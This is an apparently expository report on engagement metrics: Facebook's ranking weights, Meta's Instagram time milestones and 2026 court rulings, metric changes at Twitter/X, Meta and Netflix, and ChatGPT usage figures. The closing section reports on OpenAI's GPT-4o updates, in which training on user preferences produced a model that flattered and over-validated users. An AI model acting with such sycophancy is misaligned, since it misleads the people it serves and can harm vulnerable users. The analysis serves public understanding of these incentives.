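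The weights favor posts that people argue about. Suppose a photograph of a friend's new baby gets 200 likes and nothing else, for a score of 200 before any multipliers. A post about a local election gets 40 likes, 20 angry emojis and 10 long comments from people quarreling. It scores 40 + 100 + 300 = 440 before multipliers, although far fewer people responded to it. An insult in a long comment counts as a meaningful interaction unless the software can recognize it as an insult.

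Facebook's own researchers found this kind of effect, writing that "misinformation, toxicity, and violent content are inordinately prevalent among reshares". Political parties in Europe told the company that they had changed what they posted because of the new ranking. One party in Poland estimated that it had gone from an even mix of positive and negative posts to 80% negative. That figure is the party's own estimate, and parties may have had other reasons to attack their opponents. In response to the Journal's reporting, Facebook pointed out that partisan divisions had been growing for decades before the company existed.

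A later change gives cleaner evidence because Facebook altered a single weight. Jeremy Merrill and Will Oremus of the Washington Post reported in *Five points for anger, one for a 'like'* (2021) that the company gradually reduced the weight it had given the angry emoji years earlier, and set it to zero in September 2020. Its data scientists found that users then saw less misinformation and less disturbing content but were just as active on Facebook.

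Facebook also found MSI hard to give up. In 2020, staff proposed to stop boosting posts that were predicted to be reshared through long chains of people. Zuckerberg accepted the change for health and civic topics but, according to an internal note quoted by Hagey and Horwitz, would not extend it if there was "a material tradeoff with MSI impact". Facebook did not report MSI to investors. Anyone following the company in 2018 could see that time spent had fallen and might have concluded that engagement mattered less to Facebook, even though it was optimizing the feed for a different kind of engagement.

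### Forty minutes a day, rising to 46

In February 2026 Zuckerberg testified at a trial in Los Angeles, in a suit by a 20-year-old woman who said that Instagram and YouTube had addicted her as a child. Her lawyer, Mark Lanier, confronted him with his earlier statement to Congress that he did not give the Instagram team goals for increasing the time people spend. Daily Journal's *Zuckerberg defends Instagram policies in first bellwether social media addiction trial* (2026) reports that Lanier challenged the statement with goal-setting papers and with other documents containing "milestones" that projected daily use of Instagram rising from 40 minutes per user in 2023 to 46 minutes by 2026.

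Zuckerberg replied that the company had time goals earlier in its history and that he then decided to have teams focus on "utility and value". *Mark Zuckerberg Quizzed on Kids’ Instagram Use in Landmark Social Media Trial* (2026), an Associated Press report carried by Education Week, gives the same explanation. It accounts for the 2015 email and the 2016 Instagram email, since both predate the change he described, but not for the milestones, which run to 2026.

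The milestones could still be consistent with his testimony if they were forecasts. A company that expects its product to improve may expect people to use it more, and it needs such projections to plan computing capacity and advertising sales. Shashi Thakur at Google made a similar distinction when he called daily users a "tracking metric". A milestone is a target, whatever the company calls it, if managers respond to a shortfall by asking a team to make up the missing minutes rather than by revising the projection. The accounts of the testimony do not report what Meta did when Instagram was behind a milestone.

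Going from 40 to 46 minutes is a rise of 15% over three years, or just under 5% a year. That is much slower than 12% in one year, and it could plausibly come from ordinary improvements to the product. But targets are also often set as a series of rising values with dates, and "milestone" usually means something people are trying to reach. On this evidence, Zuckerberg's statement to Congress is doubtful but not proven false.

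Meta has also kept presenting time spent to investors as a sign of success. In July 2025 Zuckerberg told them that better recommendations had increased time spent by 5% on Facebook and 6% on Instagram that quarter. He told the Los Angeles jury that he did not care what happened in "the next quarter or so" and wanted people to have a good experience. Both statements could be sincere if he believes that a better experience leads people to spend more time, as he went on to argue.

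### Whether longer use shows value

Zuckerberg described time spent as a "proxy" for whether people find the platform valuable. He testified that his basic assumption was that "if something is valuable, then people will do it more". He distinguished using time spent as a proxy from telling a team to get people to spend a certain amount of time. Lanier asked whether people might also do something more because they were addicted to it. Zuckerberg said he was not sure how to respond, but allowed that it could be true, though he did not think it applied to Instagram.

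There are good reasons for the assumption. People can close Instagram whenever they like and spend the time on something else. The New Mexico judge, who ruled against Meta on nearly everything, accepted that its platforms help people keep in touch with friends and family, find communities and run small businesses. In an internal survey of teenagers that both sides cited in Oakland, 41% felt positive after using the apps, while one in five felt worse.

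Zuckerberg said that value leads to use, but time spent is a reliable proxy for value only if use also comes from value. If notifications, autoplay or compulsion can also lengthen a visit, a rise from 40 to 46 minutes could reflect a better product, a more insistent one, or some of each. Meta had evidence that these other causes mattered for some users. An internal presentation from August 2022 reported that 18.3% of the teenagers who used Instagram in a given week showed behaviors associated with problematic use, and that 7.4% used it at hours when most people would be losing sleep. Minutes spent on Instagram at those hours raise the average as much as minutes spent chatting with a friend after school.

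For this reason, time spent is the weakest proxy when a company is choosing between versions of a product, which is when it most needs one. If two versions of Instagram differ only in how often they send notifications, longer visits to one may just be an effect of the notifications. Meta also can't check the minutes against solved tasks, as in the example of the two assistants, because people often open Instagram without a task in mind.

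Arvind Narayanan, who testified in New Mexico as an expert on social media algorithms, proposed that Meta ask users more often what they value, give less weight to signals such as what holds their attention, and measure value over the long run. He had found that Meta's experiments were typically very short. Meta could still consider usage under these proposals, but it cannot tell from minutes alone whether more time meant more value. It can learn this by asking people a month later whether their time was worthwhile.

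Narayanan's testimony also raises doubt about how much it matters that Zuckerberg dropped the time goals. Recommendation algorithms select and rank posts according to goals that developers set, and the New Mexico judge found that Meta optimizes its algorithms for engagement and time spent. According to an internal presentation from June 2023, ranking for teenagers was "especially driven by engagement terms". A company can stop telling employees to increase time spent but leave its software optimized for it, and that software makes far more choices than a product team does.

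### The verdicts in Los Angeles and New Mexico

Usage goals became important in court partly because a US law, Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, generally protects online services from liability for what their users post. People who sue over harm from social media therefore tend to argue that the company's own design caused it, and internal goals help show what the company was designing for. The New Mexico judge held that Section 230 did not block the state's claim because the claim concerned features rather than users' posts.

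The Los Angeles jury found Meta and Google, which owns YouTube, negligent on March 25, 2026. It awarded the woman $3 million in compensation and $3 million in punitive damages, with Meta to pay 70%, or $4.2 million, according to Michigan Public's *Jury finds Meta and Google negligent in social media harms trial* (2026). TikTok and Snap had settled with her before the trial. Meta and Google had argued that her difficulties came largely from a troubled home and predated her use of their apps. The verdict held the companies responsible for one person's depression and anxiety. The jurors did not have to decide whether the milestones were goals or whether Zuckerberg had misled Congress, and a finding of negligence does not show which documents persuaded them. Both companies said they would appeal, according to Riley's *Social Media Verdicts Spur Online Product Safety Reassessments*.

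A day earlier, a jury in Santa Fe had found that Meta willfully violated New Mexico's Unfair Practices Act, a consumer protection law that concerns what a company tells its customers, as Newsday (2026) reported. The court instructed jurors to count the people under 18 in New Mexico who had used the platforms because Meta had not properly informed them of the alleged risks, or who would have stayed away if it had. They counted 75,000 violations and imposed the maximum penalty of $5,000 for each, a total of $375 million. The jury did not rule on whether Meta may set a goal for time spent.

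The judge, Bryan Biedscheid of New Mexico's First Judicial District Court, came closer to that question in the second phase of the case, which he decided without a jury. On August 6 he ruled that Meta's platforms were a public nuisance, meaning an unreasonable interference with a right that the whole public shares, "because their purpose and effect is to optimize engagement", including in ways that harm teenagers. This is the only one of the three cases in which a court made findings about what Meta optimized for. The court found that Meta had built features to maximize engagement, which is the third step (the design decision), and that these features harmed teenagers, which is the fourth (the effect on users). It made no findings about how many minutes managers asked any team to reach.

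The finding of harm is more open to dispute than the finding about design. Three of Meta's experts testified that studies do not definitively establish that social media causes mental health problems. Biedscheid thought their analysis was too restrictive. He relied on the evidence as a whole, including an estimate that one in ten New Mexico children aged 11 to 17 had a mental health concern they would not have had without social media. He acknowledged that teenagers use YouTube and TikTok more than Meta's apps and that many other conditions in the state affect their health. But the legal standard he applied required only that Meta be a substantial cause of the harm, not the main one.

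Biedscheid ordered Meta to pay $567 million into a fund for prevention and treatment, on top of the jury's penalty. He also limited users under 18 to 90 hours a month, or about three hours a day, and restricted Meta's AI chatbots. PBS's *A New Mexico judge ordered new child safeguards for Meta* (2026) reports that the safeguards apply only to children in New Mexico, that Meta has no deadline for introducing them, and that the company said it would appeal.

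### The trial in Oakland

The states' federal trial against Meta began in Oakland on August 18, 2026, and ended without a verdict. California, Colorado, Kentucky and New Jersey argued the case for a larger coalition, accusing Meta of misleading the public about the risks to young people and of collecting data on children under 13 without their parents' consent. The jury was only advisory, according to The Next Web, and Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers was to decide liability. The parties settled after jurors had heard from two former Meta insiders and, briefly, from Adam Mosseri, the head of Instagram, according to Daily Journal.

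Gonzalez Rogers signed the settlement as a consent judgment on August 26, which makes its terms enforceable in court. Meta denied the allegations and admitted no liability, so the court did not rule on the "teen time spent" email or any other usage goal. PPC Land's *Meta blocks teens from Facebook and Instagram after two hours a day* (2026) calculates from the settlement's schedules that Meta will pay 51 states and territories at least $12.2 billion, most of it over ten years. The maximum is $17.2 billion, but the states receive the additional money only if payment conditions are met and Snap, TikTok and YouTube accept comparable limits.

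Under the settlement, teenagers by default lose access to most of Facebook and Instagram after a total of two hours a day, and between midnight and six in the morning. Only a parent can loosen either limit. Meta must also interrupt teenagers after 60 and 90 minutes of use in a day, hide the number of likes, silence notifications at night and during school hours, and offer a feed that shows posts from accounts they follow in chronological order. The California Attorney General's *Attorney General Bonta Secures Transformative $17 Billion Settlement with Meta* (2026) presents these measures as a response to features that drive compulsive use.

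A two-hour limit mainly affects heavy users. Someone who spends 46 minutes a day on Instagram, the average Meta projected for 2026, would still have more than an hour left for Facebook. The limit matters much more for teenagers like the top 1% of Facebook's teenage users in New Mexico, who spent at least 290 minutes a day on that app alone. Cutting the longest sessions would also lower average time spent, so Meta has agreed to a decline, for this group of users, in a figure it has often highlighted to investors.

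Meta can recover some of the loss, because messaging and videos of at least 22 minutes do not count toward the two hours. According to PPC Land, this gives Meta an incentive to move teenagers toward longer videos. Meta cannot suggest that switch to a teenager who has just reached the limit, but it can still promote long videos earlier in the day. An independent auditor will check whether Meta has put the measures in place and will receive data on how well the interruptions work. The terms PPC Land describes govern what teenagers can do in the apps and do not prevent Meta from giving its teams a new goal for time spent.

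## What happened when companies changed the figure they reported

In February 2024 Meta stopped reporting how many people use Facebook. Twitter, its successor X, and Netflix have also replaced figures that investors had followed for years. These changes are a rough test of whether reporting a figure affects what a company builds or only how the company looks.

If managers change course because investors react to a figure, product decisions should change after the company starts publishing a new one. If companies instead publish whichever figure already looks good, the new figure should be doing better than the old one when they switch, and the product should stay much the same.

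### What financial executives would give up to meet a target

Investors' reactions can change a product only if managers are willing to make different decisions for the sake of a published number. For *The economic implications of corporate financial reporting*, Graham, Harvey and Rajgopal (2005) surveyed 401 financial executives and interviewed another 20. In the study, 78% admitted to sacrificing long-term value to make reported profits rise steadily.

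Graham and colleagues reported that most managers would also avoid starting a worthwhile project if it meant missing analysts' earnings forecast for the quarter. By "worthwhile" they meant that the project had a positive net present value, meaning its future returns, converted into today's money, exceed its cost. Suppose a new product costs $10 million this quarter and will bring in returns worth $13 million in today's money. Going ahead would gain shareholders $3 million, but most of these managers would hold off if the $10 million pushed the quarter's profit below the forecast. Jerry Dischler weighed a similar trade-off when he asked whether Google should undo improvements to Chrome to meet its quarterly plan.

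*Three of Four Financial Executives Willing to Sacrifice Shareholder Value*, from Duke's Fuqua School of Business, reports that the researchers had expected executives to adjust the accounts. They were surprised to find that executives changed what the business did instead.

The survey dates from late 2003 and records what people said about their own conduct. The 2004 working paper by Graham and colleagues describes the 78% as executives who "would" give up value, so the figure may reflect willingness more than past acts. The survey also concerns earnings rather than user counts. Accounting standards and auditors limit how far a company can raise its reported profit through accounting alone, which may be why managers change how they run the business. A company can easily redefine its user count, so companies may be more likely to make cosmetic changes to usage figures than to earnings, and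 less likely to change the business to raise usage.

### Twitter's "monetizable" daily users

Twitter's main user figure used to be monthly active users. It counted people who had logged in at least once in 30 days through Twitter's website or apps, by text message, or through other companies' apps. In February 2019, Twitter announced that it would drop this figure after the next quarter and report "monetizable" daily active users (mDAU) (Twitter, 2019). These are people who log in on a given day through Twitter.com or a Twitter app that can show ads. Each quarter, Twitter reports the average of the daily counts.

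Twitter said it wanted outsiders to follow one metric that reflected its goal of giving people something valuable every day and earning money from that use. It added that other companies' daily counts included people who saw no ads, and that it was not trying to publish the largest number it could.

Over the previous year, Twitter's monthly users had fallen from 330 million to 321 million, while the new figure, monetizable daily users, had risen from 115 million to 126 million. *MAUs Are Falling, And Twitter’s Going To Stop Reporting On Them*, an article in the advertising trade publication AdExchanger, concluded that Twitter had something to hide.

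Twitter's explanation may still have been sincere. The DAU/MAU ratio implied by the two counts had risen from about 35% to 39%, or from between ten and eleven days of use a month to nearly twelve. Some of that increase could have come from occasional users leaving, but daily use was also growing, with 11 million more people on Twitter on an average day.

The figure wasn't new to Twitter's managers. Since 2016, the company had published the growth rate of the same measure, under the name DAU, but not the number itself. Morris (2018) reported that analysts complained in February 2018 that a 12% increase meant little without that number. On the 2019 earnings call, chief financial officer Ned Segal told analysts that the company's priorities, and their order, had not changed. Segal was answering a question about spending, according to the transcript in Statementdog's *推特 (TWTR) 2018 Q4 法說會逐字稿*,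 but he would probably have answered differently if the company had been reorganizing its work around a new target.

Twitter's shares fell by nearly 10% that day, according to SiliconANGLE's *Twitter shares drop 10% on lower user numbers and higher expenses* (2019). The new metric may have had little to do with the fall, because Twitter also forecast that its expenses would rise by about 20% in 2019 and that its operating income for the next quarter would be between $5 million and $35 million. Operating income in the same quarter a year earlier was $74.9 million, according to Fortune (2019).

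The strongest evidence that mDAU influenced decisions comes from a former insider. Peiter Zatko, Twitter's head of security until the company fired him in January 2022, filed a complaint with US regulators that July. The complaint asserts that executives could win bonuses of as much as $10 million tied to growth in daily users, and that nothing explicitly rewarded them for reducing spam, as the Press Herald reported. According to Vice, it also alleges that:

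- Twitter dropped monthly users because the count fell whenever the company banned large numbers of fake accounts.
- An executive said that Twitter had "intentionally and knowingly deprioritized" the health of the platform to focus on mDAU.
- An executive proposed switching off a system that restricted suspected spam accounts until someone confirmed by phone that a person controlled them.

If the allegations are true, mDAU was an internal target with a lot of money attached, and it affected the company's priorities. Twitter called the complaint a false narrative "riddled with inconsistencies and inaccuracies" and said it had fired Zatko for poor performance. The proposal about the spam system shows what someone was willing to suggest, but not that Twitter did it. Zatko also disputed the published number less than the headlines implied. The Columbia Journalism Review cited the Bloomberg columnist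 Matt Levine, who read the complaint as accepting Twitter's estimate that fewer than 5% of its monetizable daily users were spam or bots.

When Twitter reported monthly users, banning a million fake accounts could lower its headline figure by a million. If the new metric, mDAU, already excluded most fake accounts, banning them barely changed it. The switch therefore removed a reason to leave fake accounts alone, which complicates the charge that mDAU discouraged the fight against spam. It did not give Twitter a new reason to ban them.

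### X's total user seconds

Elon Musk bought Twitter in October 2022, took it off the stock market and later renamed it X. On January 4, 2024, Musk posted a graph of a new figure, the total seconds people spent on X. The seven-day average was 360.7 billion, which Musk described as "incredible usage growth". *Elon Musk’s new ‘user seconds’ metric is another curious chapter* (Robison, 2024) reported that Musk chose the figure because cumulative seconds on Android and iOS devices are, in his words, the "hardest to game". A source inside X similarly said that daily and monthly counts include any logged-in bot.

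The average appears to be a daily one, which would make it about 100 million hours a day. That could mean 200 million people spending half an hour each or 400 million spending fifteen minutes. The total would not show a fall in the number of users if the remaining ones stayed longer. X did not explain how it measured the seconds, and few other companies publish a comparable total. The seven days also included holidays, when many people have more time for their phones. Robison's source described usage over the previous year as "mostly flat".

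X had no publicly traded shares, so there was no share price reaction, but there is good evidence about the product. In October 2023, three months before publishing the new figure, Musk wrote that "our algorithm tries to optimize time spent on X". Links to other websites therefore got less attention, because people who follow them leave X. Axios' *Musk says X discourages links in posts* (2023) quoted the post, in which Musk advised people to publish long posts on X instead.

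This is an unusually direct account of how a usage goal affected a product. A reader who wants the article behind a headline is worse off if the feed hides the link. But X adopted this design before the figure was public, so the figure can't have caused it. Musk appears to have published a number that X was already trying to increase.

A year later, in January 2025, Musk criticized the measure when he announced a change to the feed to promote more informative and entertaining posts, as Social Media Today reported. He wrote that the goal was to maximize "unregretted user-seconds", and that negative posts increased the time people spent but not the time they were glad to have spent. That is a reasonable criticism of total seconds, but Musk did not explain in his post how X would distinguish regretted from unregretted time, and outsiders could not check whether unregretted time went up.

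xAI, the developer of the chatbot Grok, took over X in March 2025, and SpaceX, Musk's rocket company, acquired xAI in February 2026. The prospectus for SpaceX's stock market listing reports about 550 million users for X, below an earlier figure of 600 million, according to Social Media Today. But the key metric in the prospectus for the division that includes both X and Grok is the power capacity of its computing facilities, according to Ordway Labs, a billing software company. That metric doesn't measure whether people enjoy using X.

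### Meta's daily active people

On February 1, 2024, Meta stopped reporting Facebook's daily and monthly users, as well as the number of people who used any of its apps in a month. It kept "daily active people", its daily count across all its apps, and began to report changes in ad volume and ad prices by region. Susan Li, the chief financial officer, said on the earnings call that Meta had signaled this move when it introduced the combined figures. Insider Monkey published the transcript as *Meta Platforms, Inc. (NASDAQ:META) Q4 2023 Earnings Call Transcript* (2024).

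Meta kept the fastest-growing of the four counts, daily active people, which had risen by 8% in a year to 3.19 billion, according to Meta (2024). Facebook's daily users had grown by 6% and its monthly users by 3%. None of the discontinued figures was falling, so Meta had less to hide than Twitter did, but it would no longer have to announce any future decline at Facebook. Someone who gives up Facebook but still opens WhatsApp every day still counts as a daily active person.

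In principle, the combined figure should also put less pressure on each app, because it doesn't rise when a daily WhatsApp user opens Instagram as well. If public figures strongly influenced product decisions, Meta might have become less concerned with the use of individual apps after the change.

There is no sign of that. On the same call, Li reported that daily time spent watching video had grown by more than 25% in a year and said that Facebook would focus heavily on unifying its video features and the ranking behind them. Documents that lawyers later showed to Zuckerberg included milestones for daily minutes on Instagram from 2023 to 2026, covering the periods before and after the change.

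Investors don't seem to have minded when Meta dropped its Facebook numbers. MBI Deep Dives' *Meta 4Q'23 Update*, an investment newsletter, said that investors usually "assume the worst" when a company drops an important figure. But it reported that Meta's shares had risen about 60% since the previous quarterly report, including the reaction that evening. Meta had announced its first dividend and a $50 billion increase in share buybacks the same day, and its quarterly operating income had more than doubled. That news would have made any worry about the missing numbers hard to detect.

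### Netflix's subscribers and viewing hours

For most of Netflix's history, investors watched how many subscribers it added each quarter. In April 2024 it announced that it would stop reporting subscriber numbers and average revenue per subscriber, starting in 2025. It wanted investors to look at revenue and operating margin instead. It also called time spent its "best proxy" for customer satisfaction, arguing that people who watch more value the service more and stay subscribed longer, according to TheWrap's *Netflix to Stop Reporting Subscriber Numbers in 2025*. Zuckerberg defended time spent on Instagram in much the same terms.

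The share price reaction is more informative here than in the other cases, because the rest of the news was good. Netflix had beaten forecasts for revenue, earnings and new subscribers, and its subscriber count was up 16% in a year. Its shares fell anyway. Axios' *Netflix will stop reporting subscriber numbers in 2025* (2024) attributed the fall to the reporting change, and Reuters' *Netflix slips as move to end sharing subscriber count raises growth doubts* (2024) linked the fall to fears that growth would slow. Those fears had some basis, because Netflix had recently gained subscribers by forcing many people who borrowed passwords to pay for their own accounts, which it could do only once. Hetzner (2024), in *Netflix shocks market with plan to stop reporting subscribers*, pointed out that the quarterly counts would end after this growth had passed.

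Netflix had published total viewing hours twice a year since 2023, and in 2025 it began releasing them with its earnings. Hours grew slowly, by 1.5% in 2025 and 2% in the first half of 2026. In July 2026, Netflix's *Q2 26 Shareholder Letter* (2026) told investors that "not all hours are equal" and that quality and variety mattered too. From 2027, Netflix will publish the hours once a year, separately from its earnings, to keep attention on revenue and operating profit. Morningstar's *Netflix Earnings* said that Netflix was again playing down a metric it had highlighted.

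Netflix's shares fell by more than 8% in after-hours trading (Quartz, 2026). This time there was other bad news. Revenue was slightly below forecasts, and the company's guidance for the next quarter was lower than analysts had expected on revenue, operating income and margin (S&P Global, 2026).

Netflix is right that hours viewed don't fully measure a program's value. Live events take just over 5% of its 2026 spending on programs but account for about 1% of viewing, so an hour of live viewing costs roughly five times the average. A company that cared only about hours would cut live events. But they produced six of Netflix's ten best days for new sign-ups in the past five years, and the company is buying more of them, including more American football.

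Netflix stopped reporting its subscriber count every quarter in 2025. It has since begun testing free trials for new customers again in several countries, so its managers are evidently still pursuing subscribers, who bring in the revenue. Analysts also still count them. S&P Global put the total at 335.7 million in July 2026 and compared it with forecasts.

Readers also need that total to interpret the hours. Netflix's 97 billion hours over six months come to about 1 hour and 36 minutes a day for each subscription. If subscriptions grew by more than 2% over the year, the average household watched less, even though total hours rose. The shareholder letter gives the hours but not the number of subscribers, so its readers can't work this out.

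### Choosing a figure and living with it

In most of these changes, the company moved attention away from a weak or weakening figure:

| Change | Figure dropped or played down | Figure adopted or kept |
|---|---|---|
| Twitter, February 2019 | Monthly users: down 3% | Monetizable daily users: up by about a tenth |
| X, January 2024 | No regular user count; usage "mostly flat", according to a source at X | Total user seconds: rising, according to Musk |
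| Meta, February 2024 | Facebook monthly users: up 3%; Facebook daily users: up 6% | Daily active people: up 8% |
| Netflix, April 2024 | Subscribers: up 16%, but likely to slow | Revenue: a record quarter |
| Netflix, July 2026 | Viewing hours: up 2% | Revenue: up 13% |

The order of events also suggests that companies choose flattering figures. Twitter had tracked monetizable daily users since at least 2016, X's feed favored time spent before Musk published that figure in seconds, and Meta and Netflix already had the figures they switched to reporting. None of the four is known to have redesigned its product because it changed the figure it reported. Product decisions are mostly private, though, so a redesign for that reason could have gone unnoticed.

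If investors expect companies to report only flattering figures, they will assume that a missing number is a bad one, so companies with good numbers will keep publishing them. This may be why Netflix's shares fell in 2024, despite otherwise good results, after it said it would stop reporting subscriber numbers. Managers also have a reason to keep a familiar figure strong for as long as they can, since dropping it will attract attention.

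A figure that a company chose because it looked good can therefore put pressure on managers later. In 2019, Twitter asked investors to judge it by mDAU. By the end of 2021, mDAU had reached 217 million, and Twitter was forecasting faster growth in 2022. If Zatko's account of the bonuses is right, executives' pay also depended on the number by then, and Twitter's reasons for adopting it no longer mattered much to anyone deciding how hard to fight spam.

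Twitter, X, Meta and Netflix all chose which figures to report and when to change them. Researchers could measure this pressure better if a regulator required some companies to publish a figure and did not require it of similar ones. Companies would not have picked the figure to make themselves look good, so any later difference between the two groups' products would be easier to attribute to disclosure.

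## ChatGPT: weekly users, daily return and the GPT-4o updates

OpenAI has announced ChatGPT's weekly users alongside most of its recent funding rounds. Its product team also tracked how many people came back each day. In April 2025 OpenAI released a version of the assistant that had done well on that measure, despite objections from the staff responsible for ChatGPT's tone. Users complained that the new version flattered them, and OpenAI withdrew it within days. OpenAI's account of the episode differs from its employees' accounts on some important points.

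### Weekly users and the value of the company

OpenAI's *New funding to build towards AGI* (2025), published on March 31, reported in one sentence that the company had raised $40 billion at a $300 billion valuation and that 500 million people used ChatGPT every week. At its developer conference that October, OpenAI (2025) reported more than 800 million weekly users. The news site Digital Watch reported that number under the headline *ChatGPT reaches 800 million weekly users as OpenAI’s value hits $500 billion*. In February 2026, OpenAI's *Scaling AI for everyone* (2026) announced $110 billion of new investment and reported more than 900 million weekly users.

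OpenAI's *DevDay 2026 Recap* (2026), published on September 29, put the count at 1.2 billion. That week OpenAI was planning to raise $30 billion at a valuation of around $1.4 trillion, Palazzolo reported in *Why OpenAI’s DevDay Looked Like Catch-Up*. Investors were less interested than the company had hoped. It now wants at most $20 billion at a $1.25 trillion valuation, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Delays IPO to First Half of 2027 as Fundraising Continues* (2026). By early November it had reportedly raised $11 billion at that valuation (Deutscher, *OpenAI reportedly raises $11B in new funding at $1.25T valuation*, 2026).

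| Date | Weekly users announced | Valuation | Valuation per weekly user |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2025 | 500 million | $300 billion | $600 |
| October 2025 | over 800 million | $500 billion | about $625 |
| March 2026 | over 900 million | $852 billion | about $950 |
| Autumn 2026 | 1.2 billion | $1.25 trillion | about $1,040 |

During 2025, OpenAI's valuation rose at nearly the same rate as its number of users. Its revenue was growing too, so this doesn't show that investors priced the company by its users. In the six months after October, the valuation per user rose by about half, so investors were evidently paying for something besides the number of users.

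User growth was slowing by then. ChatGPT added about 50 million weekly users a month between March and October 2025, but only about 20 million a month between October and late February 2026. In July 2026, The Information reported that ChatGPT was still just short of a billion weekly users seven months after OpenAI's target date, so the target was probably around the end of 2025.

The latest count may not be comparable with the earlier ones, which covered only ChatGPT. That summer, CTV News reported, OpenAI wrote that its "models" reached more than one billion "active users", without mentioning ChatGPT or a time period. In September, OpenAI cited "our collective 1.2B weekly users", which seems to cover all its products. It did not explain whether someone who uses both ChatGPT and its coding tool, Codex, counts once or twice.

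A public prospectus should settle such questions, but OpenAI has not published one. It filed confidentially in June 2026, so regulators can review the draft while it stays private. OpenAI announced the filing because it expected the news to leak, and wrote that some of its plans were "likely easier as a private company", according to CBS News' *OpenAI says it filed confidential IPO*. Until the prospectus appears, OpenAI's usage figures come from blog posts and speeches, which don't include the information the SEC asks listed companies to provide about how each figure is defined and how managers use it.

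### Training on the answers people preferred

GPT-4o, which OpenAI released in May 2024, was ChatGPT's default model until August 2025. Researchers trained updates to it partly on users' choices. Millions of times a day, ChatGPT showed a user two slightly different answers to a question, and the user picked one. People involved in the training described it to the Wall Street Journal, whose later article on the model's retirement appears on the Greek news site To Vima. Staff called the method "local user preference optimization", or LUPO.

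OpenAI has not explained how it turned these choices into training. The usual technique gives every answer a score, *r*, and fits the scores so that the gap between two answers predicts how often people choose one over the other:

P(user chooses A over B) = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B))

Suppose 60% of users prefer a flattering answer (A) to a plain one (B). The gap between the scores is then the natural logarithm of 0.6 ÷ 0.4, or about 0.41. Reinforcement learning makes the higher-scoring answer more likely, while developers usually add a penalty for moving too far from the original model. If training fully balances the two, the result is:

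new odds of A over B = old odds × e^((r_A − r_B) ÷ β)

Here β is the strength of the penalty. If the original model gave the two answers equally often and β is 1, the trained model flatters 60% of the time, matching users' choices. If β is 0.1, the odds of flattery become 1.5 to the tenth power, or about 58 to 1, and the model flatters about 98% of the time. A mild preference among users can thus lead the model to flatter nearly all of them, including most of the 40% who preferred the plain answer.

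Comparisons like these have an advantage over usage counts because both answers respond to the same person and question, so a difference in votes must come from the answers or from chance. But users choose before they have acted on the advice, so they may favor an answer that later turns out to be wrong. LUPO also did not reward the model for bringing people back, so it would have raised daily use only if people return more often to a model that gives the kind of answer they choose.

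According to the Journal, people inside OpenAI credited GPT-4o with big jumps in daily active users in 2024 and 2025. They also recalled that early versions trained heavily on user signals had improved little on internal tests of science and reasoning. Because the model was so popular, engineers kept relying on these signals in later updates, although some staff had warned that overusing them could make the model unsafe.

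The April 2025 update added another reward, based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI explained that a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong, but that user feedback can also favor agreeable answers. The update also changed how ChatGPT used memory and fresher data. OpenAI's early assessment was that each change had looked beneficial on its own, but that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check. *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI's first statement, said that the company had "focused too much on short-term feedback".

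### How HH reached the public

*What OpenAI Did When ChatGPT Users Lost Touch With Reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025), a New York Times investigation, gives the fullest account from inside the company. It is based on interviews with more than 40 current and former employees, some of whom spoke with OpenAI's approval and others anonymously. Nick Turley, who became head of ChatGPT in 2025, told the reporters that OpenAI had hired an audience measurement company in early 2023 to track how often people used the product each hour, day, week and month. This was controversial among colleagues who judged their work by how impressive it was. By April 2025, the rate at which people returned daily or weekly had become an important measure.

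Engineers made many candidates for the April update, each trained slightly differently. They kept the handful that scored highest on intelligence and safety tests and gave these to some users in an A/B test. A version that staff called HH was the clear winner. Four employees told the reporters that users preferred its answers and were more likely to come back to it daily.

OpenAI partly confirmed this, writing that the people who tried the model seemed to like it, but it gave no usage results. The claim that HH raised daily return therefore depends on the four employees' word, and neither they nor OpenAI has said publicly how large the increase was.

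HH also had to pass what OpenAI calls a "vibe check", in which experienced staff talk with a model and judge how it comes across. A member of Model Behavior, the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone, told the Times that the team thought HH seemed off because it was too eager to keep conversations going and to validate users in over-the-top language. Three employees said the team had set up a Slack channel to discuss the sycophancy.

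OpenAI says some testers felt the model's behavior was slightly off but were more concerned about tone and style, and that sycophancy was not "explicitly flagged" in this testing. Both this and the employees' account could be true if the team discussed sycophancy among themselves and told the people deciding on the launch something vaguer. But if the employees are right, OpenAI released HH despite a specific warning.

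OpenAI had no sycophancy test in its release process, although its rival Anthropic had developed one in 2022. Managers had to weigh good test scores and a successful A/B test against the judgment of a few colleagues. OpenAI says it launched the model "due to the positive signals from the users who tried out the model", and that this was the wrong call. The company and its employees agree on this, which makes the release decision the best-documented part of the case.

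The rollout began on Thursday, April 24, and finished the next day. Complaints started immediately. When one user asked whether a "soggy cereal cafe" was a good business idea, ChatGPT answered that it "has potential". On Sunday night OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions to reduce the flattery, and on Monday it began a full rollback, which took about 24 hours.

People in the A/B test had liked the same model, possibly because they were reading answers about their own plans and problems. People can enjoy and even believe praise for their own business idea, but easily recognize flattery when the idea is a stranger's soggy cereal cafe. The complaints also came from OpenAI's most vocal users, who may not have been typical. If the employees' account of the test is right, OpenAI gave up some daily use by withdrawing HH, and a good return rate was not enough to keep the model in use once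 the flattery had become a public embarrassment.

### The version that came back

OpenAI replaced HH with GG, the version it had released in late March. It described GG as having "more balanced responses", but its chief executive, Sam Altman, had written on X that "the last couple of" updates made ChatGPT too sycophantic, and GG was one of them. According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, OpenAI did not want to go back further because it would have lost GG's improvements in math, science and coding.

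HH was fully available for about three days. GG had been the default for a month before that, and OpenAI did not replace GPT-4o as the default until August. Most of the publicity was about HH, but GG had far more time to affect people. The reporters found nearly 50 cases of people who had mental health crises while talking to ChatGPT. Nine were hospitalized and three died.

After the rollback, OpenAI promised to treat problems such as sycophancy, deception and unreliability as reasons to block a launch, even when A/B tests looked good. It also promised to add sycophancy tests to its release process, try some models with volunteers first, and publish the known limitations of each update. Holmstrom and Milgrom described restrictions of this kind. OpenAI did not promise to stop considering usage when it compares candidate models.

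### "Useful enough to come back to"

Three months later, on August 4, 2025, OpenAI told users in *What we're optimizing ChatGPT for* (2025) that it cares less about time spent or clicks than about whether people leave having done what they came for. It said that less time in the product is often a sign that it worked. The company also pays attention to whether people return daily, weekly or monthly, because this shows that ChatGPT is "useful enough to come back to". On the same day, it introduced reminders to take a break during long sessions.

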